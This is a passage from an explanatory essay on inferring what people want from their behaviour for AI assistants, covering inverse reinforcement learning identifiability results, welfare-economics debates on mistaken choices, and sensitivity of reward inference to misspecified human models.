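These are worst cases. An assistant could reasonably reject a reward in which a sluggish hour is 500 times as bad as a salad is good, but only by relying on a judgement about what people value, because Sam's purchases fit that reward as well as any other.

### Temptation when the planner is known

This ambiguity matters for an assistant that tries to correct for temptation, because the assistant must learn rewards from someone who discounts the future one way and then work out what they would choose if they discounted it another way.

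*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the problem with a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. A hyperbolic discounter who divides each reward by 1 plus the delay values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive planner joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't join. A third type, which Skalse and Abate call *resolute*, sticks to the original plan and exercises.

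They prove that noisy versions of all three types leave the reward too ambiguous to identify the best policy under steady, exponential discounting. This holds even if the assistant has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts. For every true reward function, another produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy. The result covers nearly all environments in which actions affect what happens next. It does not apply when the steady discount factor matches the person's discounting over the first step, but the problem still arises then in some environments with longer delays.

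If Sam discounts hyperbolically and counts the next hour at half weight, a doughnut worth 5 now and −4 later leads to the same choice as one worth 3 now and nothing later. If the assistant judges lunches with a steady discount factor of 0.9, the first doughnut is worth only 1.4, less than the salad's 2, so buying it is a mistake, while the second is still worth 3, so buying it is sensible. The theorem concerns a single environment, so a change of recipe could separate the two cases.

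### When the planner is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that doesn't know the planner. They make its task as easy as possible in other respects by assuming it already knows Sam's entire policy, which is what Sam would do in every possible situation, including every canteen and recipe. The assistant can therefore predict everything Sam does and can learn nothing more by watching. Policies in their setup involve no chance, so suppose from here on that Sam takes the doughnut every time.

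A *planner-reward pair* is compatible with Sam's policy if running the planner on the reward function produces that policy. The theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof pairs any given reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs Sam's policy. Every planner that can produce the policy also belongs to a compatible pair. Knowing the planner would narrow down the reward function, but behaviour doesn't reveal the planner.

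We can also see the problem in Bayes' rule. To calculate how likely Sam's policy $\pi$ is under a reward function $R$, the assistant has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

The assistant can't calculate the sum until it assigns each planner a probability. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

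The assistant can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Its *regret* is the value it loses compared with the best policy for Sam's true reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. To see why, compare a reward function $R$ with its negative. Under $R$, regret is how far the assistant's policy falls below the best one. Under $-R$ the worst policy becomes the best, so regret is how far the assistant's policy is above the worst one. Adding the two gives

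$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max V_R - \min V_R,$$

so at least one of them is half the full range or more. Suppose that either doughnuts are worth 1 and salads −1, or the reverse. Always ordering doughnuts risks a regret of 2, and so does always ordering salads. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and even complete knowledge of Sam's policy can't give a better guarantee than that.

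Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive corrupted reward signals. In the published reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one referee thought that transferring the result had taken little effort and urged them to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead.

### Three bad explanations of Sam

That argument uses three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any behaviour perfectly but tell us nothing useful about the person. Here they are for Sam, with a more sensible explanation for comparison:

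| Explanation | What Sam wants | How Sam decides | What the assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every reward is 0 | Takes the doughnut regardless of rewards | Anything |
| Greedy | Exactly what Sam does: 1 for the doughnut, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | Doughnuts |
| Anti-greedy | Anything but what Sam does: −1 for the doughnut, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Anything but doughnuts |
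| Tempted | Salad | Gives in at the counter | Salad, perhaps after asking Sam |

The degenerate pairs also fit everything else Sam does. If Sam trips on the stairs, the greedy Sam wanted to trip and the anti-greedy Sam wanted not to. The indifferent and greedy versions of Sam never make a mistake, and everything the anti-greedy version does is a mistake.

### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

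Most people would reject these explanations as contrived. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and this often avoids the problem posed by theorems of this kind, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't here. They measure complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something.

The shortest program that describes a compatible pair can be extended to describe a degenerate one. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function makes the program output Sam's policy, and another short instruction turns that policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, this second instruction would be "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest". If the shortest program is a million bits long and the extra instructions add 200, each degenerate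 pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits to describe. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest compatible pairs.

An even simpler change reverses someone's wishes. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of the rewards it receives and then does what $p$ would do. If we give $-p$ the reward function $-R$, the two minus signs cancel, and the policy is the same one that $p$ produces from $R$. If Sam wants salad but sometimes gives in to doughnuts, the reversed pair describes someone who wants to avoid salad but whose reversed planning leads to the same choices. An assistant that accepted this description would steer Sam away from salad. The same symmetry appeared among annotators who might all have been reporting the opposite of what they thought.

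Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Sam is indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the afternoons.

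### How strong is the simplicity argument?

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the argument fails. For example, someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true pair, but they would already have to know the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can briefly express operations such as adding a minus sign or taking a maximum, as ordinary languages can. They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

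A more serious weakness is that a pair can be almost the simplest and still be far less probable than the simplest. The usual prior based on simplicity halves a pair's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the true pair were the shortest, a degenerate pair only 20 bits longer would start out about a million times less likely. The true pair could well be the shortest, since the most compact way to describe everything Sam does might be to describe what Sam wants and how Sam's mind pursues it.

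Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that any pair people would find reasonable is clearly more complex than the simplest one. They call this a conjecture and give informal arguments for it. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

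Describing all this takes a lot of information, but much of it may already be in the policy, so only the information that a reasonable pair adds matters. Their better argument is that people disagree about what is reasonable. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If several verdicts on Sam fit everything Sam does, choosing one takes information that isn't in the behaviour.

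The choice may not take much information, though. Choosing among a thousand equally simple verdicts takes about 10 bits, and the programming language determines whether building a degenerate pair takes fewer. A NeurIPS referee objected that the submitted version had not justified its assumption about complexity, and that the group of "simplest" pairs might be enormous. The referee asked for more rigorous support, but found the authors' explanation of the assumption convincing and was happy to raise the paper's score.

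Physicists trust simplicity to lead them to the real laws, even though the universe also has a degenerate description: a single law, "these events happen in this order", with no initial conditions. This may seem to undermine the argument, but rival laws of physics usually predict different results for some possible experiment. Compatible planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour from Sam in every situation, and differ only in what they imply would be good for Sam.

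A preference for simplicity might pick out the right pair of planner and reward, but nobody has shown that it does. A 2019 study gives some reason for doubt. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, its lead author, Rohin Shah, describes training a neural network to learn the planner and the reward together from simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, so this was a rough test of simplicity. Without further assumptions, optimising the learned rewards yielded about zero true reward on average, the same as optimising a random reward function would. Results improved somewhat when the network started out close to a perfect planner.

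### Speech, psychology and brain data

Sam saying "I wish I ate more salad" does not settle what Sam prefers, because speaking is also behaviour and so is already part of the policy. The indifferent Sam says those words because the planner outputs them, and the greedy Sam says them because doing so has a reward of 1.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) extends this point to everything people have written, including psychology papers. An algorithm could predict every word of these texts and still not know what anyone wanted if it lacked background knowledge about how people express preferences. One of his examples is a remark attributed to Herodotus that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader already has much of that background knowledge, and also asks whether the quotation is genuine and what experience lay behind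 it.

Armstrong leaves open whether the problem can be solved. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of preferences and biases, and an algorithm uses these labels to interpret the rest of what people have written. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring, for example, may be more like a taste than like other biases, so the algorithm would go wrong on cases beyond the labelled examples.

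Language models provide some evidence for the optimistic scenario, since even GPT-4o ranked people's motives almost exactly as other people do. But it also predicted that people would act more rationally than they do, so it may have learned both our insights and our mistakes about each other.

Psychology could also help by showing which planners people have. But most of this research, like the chess study, relies on assumptions about what people want.

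The theorem covers only behaviour. Brain data go beyond it because two minds can behave identically but work differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet, and two opposite goals could explain why. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

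If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest. The parts of a brain have no such names, so researchers would still have to decide which activity counts as a preference and which as an error in pursuing it.

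### How people read each other

People often work out what others want from very little behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem still applies to people, so people must be using shared assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

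This reply is convincing because the theorem rules out only inference without assumptions. If Sam looks at the salad bar, hesitates and takes a doughnut, a colleague may recognise temptation from having felt it. Armstrong suggests that much of our understanding of others comes from projecting our own preferences and beliefs onto them. People often agree about Sam, which shows that they share assumptions but not that the assumptions are right. Asking Sam wouldn't be an independent check either, since we would use the same assumptions to interpret the answer.

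An assistant might be able to borrow this ability instead of working out the assumptions one by one. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, an algorithm would need only a few examples to find the part of human thinking that interprets other people, and could then use it. In his pessimistic scenario, that part is so interconnected with the rest of the mind that an algorithm would already have to understand people to find it.

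## What makes a choice a mistake

An assistant needs a standard for what Sam should have bought before it can call the doughnuts a mistake. That standard has to come from some view of what is good for people, because Sam's behaviour can't provide it. Welfare economists have argued about this since the early 2000s, when some of them began proposing ways to help people whose choices depend on things like where the cake is on a cafeteria counter.

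Many accounts of mistaken choice use what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*. This method assumes that people have stable underlying preferences, and that psychological quirks distort these preferences when people choose. What someone would have chosen without the distortion is then supposed to show what is good for them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, call a decision bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

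Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) say in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe such an agent exists.

### Doubts about purification

People may not have stable preferences to uncover. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of \$7.12 to sell it. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at only \$3.12. Everyone would leave with either a mug or some money, so it shouldn't matter whether the experimenters called it selling or choosing. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 too low.

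In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) suspects that people often have no stored answer before they face a choice or a question. Someone can be worried about money, pleased about work and irritated by a mosquito bite all at once, and weigh these feelings only when they have to choose or answer. If the weights depend on what they happen to notice, the same person can honestly give two conflicting answers.

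It is also hard to say what psychology is supposed to distort. Suppose Joe buys cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. What he pays attention to explains both purchases. Infante and colleagues, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), object that calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to this explanation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already pointed out that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

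Even an undistorted preference may be for something other than the person's own good. Someone fasting for religious reasons may turn down lunch while hungry without making a mistake or expecting to benefit. Hausman argues that satisfying a preference does not in itself make a person better off. He treats preferences as evidence about well-being, and as good evidence only if they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. On this view, an assistant that helps people get what they want will sometimes act differently from one that promotes their well-being.

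### Choices that contradict each other

The easiest test to automate looks for inconsistent choices. The best-known example is the Allais paradox, in which people choose twice between gambles:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | \$500,000 for certain | 10% chance of \$2.5 million, 89% chance of \$500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of \$500,000 | 10% chance of \$2.5 million |

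Many people take A and then B. Expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, rules this out. Each option can be treated as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, \$500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so only tickets 1 to 11 can make a difference. Each option's prizes on those tickets are the same in both choices, so under the theory anyone who takes A the first time should take it again.

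The statistician Leonard Savage originally picked A and then B himself. After rewriting the gambles as tickets, he asked himself whether he would swap a certain \$500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of \$2.5 million. He found that he wouldn't, so he decided that his second choice was an error and switched it to A. Changing his first choice to B would have made him equally consistent. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with how Savage resolved the conflict, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way.

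Some people regard their own inconsistencies as errors. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people an incentive to say which consistency rules they wanted to follow, then let them reconsider any choices between lotteries that broke those rules. Many wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit. But Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, found that when people departed from supposedly rational play in economic games, most departures reflected their preferences. Breaking a rule is therefore better evidence of a mistake if the person accepts the rule.

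The test also misses errors that people make consistently. If Sam bought doughnuts every day in the false belief that the salad bar was closed, no two purchases would conflict.

### Choices based on false beliefs

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, use bets to find such beliefs. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads six times. A person can bet on tails, which gives them a 45% chance of \$1 if tails comes up, or on heads, which gives them a 55% chance of \$1 if heads comes up. Betting on tails makes sense only if they think tails has a probability of at least 55%. They might instead enjoy betting on a change of luck, but Köszegi and Rabin find this much less plausible.

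Knowing about the error can then help reveal a preference. Suppose the same person, after six heads, asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Since they think tails is more likely, they probably prefer blueberries.

Bernheim gives a reason to trust this kind of test more than the others. Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas inside, but it contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Her mistake is about what the box contains, not about which fruit she prefers. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found many errors about what an option will lead to, but none about what people value for its own sake. On this standard, Sam makes a mistake if Sam buys a doughnut because Sam wrongly believes the salad bar is closed. If Sam knows that it is open, knows how the sluggish hour feels and still buys the doughnut,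 the choice is not a mistake.

People can also have false beliefs about themselves. A teenager may start smoking believing that quitting will be easy. Another person may repeatedly bet that they will exercise the next day, then watch television instead. The lost bets show that the person's predictions were wrong, but not always whether to respect the choice to exercise or the choice to watch television.

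Köszegi and Rabin give the example of a woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics but asks for them during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her preferences if she had failed to imagine the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she had imagined it correctly and her self-control failed. They suggest looking for other behaviour that would differ depending on which explanation is right.

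### What a perfect reasoner would choose

Thaler and Sunstein go further and judge a choice against what the person would choose with perfect knowledge and self-control. To test this standard, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. They ask whether SuperReasoner, like Joe, would pick the cake or the fruit depending on which was at the front.

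SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve Joe's health and how much Joe would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If they don't, SuperReasoner can follow an inclination towards the nearer dish without breaking any rule of reasoning. If we insist that a rational person must always have a definite ranking, SuperReasoner might have to invent one, and it would be strange to say that Joe had held that ranking all along.

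This argument works only when the relevant facts don't settle which option is better. Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes when they pay more than they need to for identical electricity, since practically everyone would rather pay less. The cafeteria offers no option that practically everyone would prefer.

### Regret and commitment

Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's real preference without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and choosing the cake is a mistake.

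Infante and colleagues answer that regret depends on the situation too. Joe regrets the cake when he notices his waistline in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might regret having to eat fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. Asking Joe which moment shows his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when we ask. Sugden makes a similar point in a reply to Sunstein. If a person's view of what makes them better off varies with the context, we can't use that view to decide which context they should choose in.

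Hausman's defenders could instead look for a version of Joe whose beliefs, intentions and preferences are consistent and otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's. If Joe intends to stay healthy and believes he must eat fruit to do so, the consistent Joe might choose fruit. This approach doesn't require an inner agent. But a Joe who was willing to be a little less healthy could also be consistent, and it isn't obvious which version is closer to the real Joe.

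Paying to prevent a choice is stronger evidence that the choice is a mistake than regretting it, because the person gives up money to prevent it. Suppose Sam would pay extra each morning to make the salad order final. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that people make such commitments when the temptation is distant. Sam's morning decision therefore can't impartially settle whether the morning or the afternoon is the better time to decide.

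Economists often call an excessive focus on the moment "present bias", assuming that the long view is right. Bernheim replies that we may overthink our decisions about the future, and that people at the end of their lives tend to regret working too much.

### Choices made under unreliable conditions

Bernheim and Rangel propose setting aside choices made when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, perhaps through poor attention, memory or forecasting. They call such a choice a mistake if it conflicts with choices made in better conditions. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We can discount this choice because they aren't attending to the traffic and would act differently if they were.

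Their evidence on addiction comes from neuroscience. After repeated use of a drug, the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunctions when the person meets cues they associate with the drug. Choices made away from those cues are therefore a better guide to the person's preferences. Bernheim accepts this argument for addiction because addiction involves a particular fault in the brain, but doesn't extend it to every temptation.

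If the remaining choices still conflict, Bernheim and Rangel leave the conflict unresolved. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. In Bernheim's example, someone would accept anywhere from \$3 to \$5 for an object, depending on how the question is asked. If each way of asking is equally sound, we can conclude only that the object is worth between \$3 and \$5 to them.

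This rule avoids overruling people on weak evidence, but it can leave an assistant with very little information about what they prefer. Sam buys both doughnuts and salads at the same counter, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

We also have to decide which conditions matter, which can be difficult in cases like hunger. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as something that changes how good food is for a person. But in a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers ordering snacks for the following week chose unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. The delivery time was the same, so their hunger while ordering gave them no reason to want a different snack. We still can't tell from this whether an apple or a chocolate bar was the right choice.

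### Where the tests disagree

Applied to harder cases, the tests give conflicting answers. The table shows how each would probably judge the choice on the left.

| Choice | Inconsistent? | False belief? | Rejected on reflection? | Regretted or prevented? | Unreliable conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam asks for salad in the morning, then buys a doughnut | Yes | Not if Sam knows the effects | Unclear | Often | Disputed |
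| A smoker who wants to quit lights a cigarette | Yes | Perhaps, about quitting later | Probably | Yes | Yes, near smoking cues |
| A hungry person who is fasting refuses lunch | No | No | Not if the reasons for fasting hold up | No | No |
| Someone used to deprivation asks for nothing more | No | Perhaps, about what is possible | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| A cautious person refuses a bet that pays on average | By some rules | Not if they foresee how a loss would feel | Disputed | No | No |

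The smoker's case comes closest to unanimity. The person fasting is the reverse of Sam, because they stand by their choice to resist food. If they gave in and ate at noon, they might regret it. An assistant would get this person wrong if it treated refusing food while hungry as a sign of error, or if it always treated eating as a lapse.

Some economists would correct the cautious person's choices. Infante and colleagues discuss a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's earlier answers to questions about hypothetical gambles with health. The method fits a model with loss aversion and distorted probabilities to those answers, then replaces both with the values that count as unbiased under expected utility theory. The doctor then uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

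We can do the same with the loss-averse person who refused an even chance of winning 10 or losing 5. Removing the double weight on losses changes the value of the loss from −3.58 to −1.79, which the win's 2.40 outweighs, so the person would accept the bet under the corrected model. But refusing may not have been a mistake, because the person may simply mind losing. Infante and colleagues make the same objection about probabilities. People facing the Allais gambles choose as if they held a false belief about the chance of getting nothing, but this doesn't mean that they hold one, since they have just read that the chance is 1% and would say so if asked.

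### From bias to taste

Armstrong uses the price of chocolate to show that there is no sharp line between a bias and a preference. Almost everyone calls it a bias when the digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay. People would probably pay less to a rude seller than to a polite one, and it is debatable whether that is a bias. They would also pay less for disgusting chocolate than for delicious chocolate, which is obviously a preference. In all three cases, one detail changes and the price changes with it, so an assistant can't tell from the prices which are biases and which are preferences.

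To test whether choices are consistent, we have to decide which purchases count as the same. If chocolate from a rude seller is a different purchase from chocolate from a polite one, then paying different prices for them is consistent. Treating every detail as part of the product would make all behaviour consistent, including the response to the digits.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a detail would still matter if somebody else made the decision. If an assistant buys the chocolate, its taste still matters but the digits don't. The seller's rudeness might still matter, depending on why Sam minds it. If Sam dislikes being insulted, the problem disappears when the assistant does the shopping, but if Sam objects to giving rude people money, it remains. The assistant would need to know Sam's reasons, and two people with different reasons could be willing to pay exactly the same prices.

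### Preferences that change

People who have lived with very little may stop wanting more. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*. Someone who has eaten one small meal a day since childhood might say that it is enough, choose consistently, have no regrets, and know what other people eat. We could ask what they would want after a year of eating properly, but that year might change their preferences, and their answer would then reflect the new ones. To say that this person is badly off, we probably need a standard other than their preferences, such as whether they are well nourished.

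An assistant can also cause a change like this. If it orders doughnuts every day for a year, Sam may come to sincerely prefer them. By then Sam may have no regrets and no false beliefs, even if Sam would have paid to prevent the change before it happened. Measuring an assistant only by how satisfied people are afterwards would reward it for making their tastes easier to satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They say that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that some values can't be compared on a single scale, and that expected utility theory doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable. They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the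 system follow those standards instead.

A lunch assistant could then follow an agreed rule about respecting diets without anyone needing to know Sam's true preference. But the negotiators' judgements could still depend on context, and people who have adapted to deprivation might accept too little.

### What the technical methods assume

Most of the technical methods build their assumption about mistakes into the mathematics without defending it:

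| Method | Assumption about mistakes |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Everything the person does is worth repeating. |
| Boltzmann-rational IRL | The person wants whatever they choose most often, and their other choices are errors. |
| Dynamic discrete choice | The person chooses correctly every time, for reasons the observer may not see. |
| Models of temptation, optimism and other biases | The departures on the modeller's list are errors, and whatever remains is preference. |
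| Models of mistaken beliefs about a device | The person has the right goal but the wrong idea of how to reach it. |
| Models of limited memory or planning | The person would stand by what they would choose without the limit. |
| Reliability weights for annotators | Most annotators are right, and those who disagree with them are unreliable. |
| A language model that judges bias | The answer that the judge or the dataset marks as correct is the one people should prefer. |

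Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such models. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one home address to a person who has two, without claiming to know which is the person's real home. Similarly, a doctor could fit a consistent model to a patient's conflicting answers because a decision has to be made, as long as nobody claims that the model was hidden in the patient's mind. An assistant could treat its estimate of Sam's reward function the same way.

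Using any of these methods to choose for someone also assumes that they would value the result equally whoever chose it. Köszegi and Rabin use a deliberately absurd example to show that behaviour can't confirm this. Someone who always picks cake over a painful death might still like it best if the painful death were imposed on them, and their choices wouldn't reveal it. A milder version is plausible. Sam may enjoy a salad more after deciding against the doughnut than when an assistant orders the salad.

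## How far a slightly wrong human model misleads

No human model will match a real person exactly, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward function. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed model and how the person really decides *misspecification*. If slight misspecification causes only small errors, better psychology will steadily make assistants better at working out what people want. But Skalse and Abate warn that if it can cause large errors, the problem may be practically insurmountable.

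### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) consider an assistant that represents a person's rewards with adjustable numbers, $\theta$. For Sam, $\theta$ could be how much more a doughnut is worth than a salad. The assistant picks the $\theta$ that makes the person's actions most likely under its model of the person. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the probabilities the model gives when $\theta$ is set to the true rewards.

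Their first result is discouraging and concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how much dressing to pour. For any model and any record of actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but about whom the assistant is badly wrong, with a squared error in $\theta$ more than half the largest possible. Suppose Sam wants almost no dressing but has an odd attraction to pouring exactly 50 ml. Sam will hardly ever pour that exact amount, so the model is nearly right. But if the record consists of a single 50 ml pour, the assistant concludes that Sam loves dressing. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk would have to match the recorded actions exactly.

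Their main result excludes such quirks with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. For any action in any situation, plot the logarithm of its probability against $\theta$. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least a fixed amount $c$. Once an action starts to become less likely as $\theta$ rises, it can't become more likely again. If the condition holds,

$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\big[D_{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})\big],$$

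where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and the right-hand side averages over the situations the person gets into. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error. With unlimited data, the argument takes three steps:

1. The assistant picks the $\tilde\theta$ at which its model fits best, as measured by average log-probability. Because the curve bends by at least $c$, the fit at $\theta^*$ is worse by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$.
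2. No model can fit the data better than the person's own choice probabilities do.
3. The model's fit at $\theta^*$ falls short of that best possible fit by exactly the divergence, so $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ can't be larger than the divergence.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 1 more to Sam than a salad and Sam's $\beta$ is 1.39, but the assistant assumes a $\beta$ of 1. Sam buys doughnuts 80% of the time. Given the true reward, the assistant's model would predict 73%, so the divergence is 0.013. If the assistant considers values of $\theta$ from −2 to 2, $c$ is 0.105 and the squared error in $\theta$ can be at most 0.24. The assistant infers a $\theta$ of 1.39 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.15.

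The condition can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also prove that the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the size of the mistake, but this bound can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 4.4, more than 300 times the divergence in Sam's case.

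### Tests with simulated and real players

Hong and colleagues also tested less contrived biases. In three 8-by-4 grids, simulated people could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a closer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some people underestimated this chance, and others discounted the future more steeply than the correct factor of 0.98. The assistant's human model included neither bias, and the assistant chose among 64 possible values for the goal, from 1 to 4. When the model diverged only slightly from the simulated people, the reward errors were small, and they grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

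The pattern was similar in the Lunar Lander game, where the assistant had to infer the landing pad's position from 10,000 observations. The simulated pilots either misjudged how much power they needed to move sideways or hadn't finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing and trained an imitation policy on their combined flights. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The assistant's model of the players mixed this policy with near-perfect play. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation policy's share grew.

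This is encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. The researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct answer, whereas a psychologist who adds one bias to a model and leaves out another may not get steadily closer to the truth. Each test also had only one unknown number.

### Measuring the error in a reward

Skalse and Abate (2024) object in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the distance between two sets of rewards is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change how they rank policies. If all the rewards are very small, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses the ranking.

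STARC measures how much two reward functions differ. It first removes differences that can't affect how policies rank, such as potential shaping, then rescales each reward function to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising the inferred reward loses little of the true reward, relative to the range that policies can achieve.

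For a single choice of lunch, removing the irrelevant differences just means subtracting the average reward. Suppose the true values are 2 for a doughnut, 1 for soup and 0 for salad:

| Inferred values (doughnut, soup, salad) | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 (same preferences, larger numbers) | 20.1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 (indifferent) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 1 (unrelated to the true values) | 1.7 | 0.71 |
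| 0, 1, 2 (reversed) | 2.8 | 1 |

The harmless error has by far the largest ordinary distance. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated, but their formula gives 0.71 for unrelated rewards.)

### Harmless errors and dangerous ones

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors an assistant can make in its model of a person and still rank every policy correctly. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can have the wrong $\beta$, but the rest of the model must be right. This result applies to one person and unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the finding that $\beta$ matters when an assistant combines several people's preferences.

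The assistant can tolerate more error if it only needs to identify the best policy. The person's errors can then follow any pattern, as long as the best action is always the most likely one and every action has some chance of being chosen. If Sam prefers salad but gives in to doughnuts 80% of the time, the first condition isn't met. An assistant that assumes people always choose perfectly can't tolerate any errors.

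Even finding the best policy requires exactly the right discount factor and exactly the right *dynamics*, the probabilities of what each action leads to. A 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate proves that however small the error in either, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 or more from the true one on the STARC measure. This applies to almost any model with steady discounting, including Boltzmann rationality. In 2023, they had presumed that nearly right values would lead to similar rewards.

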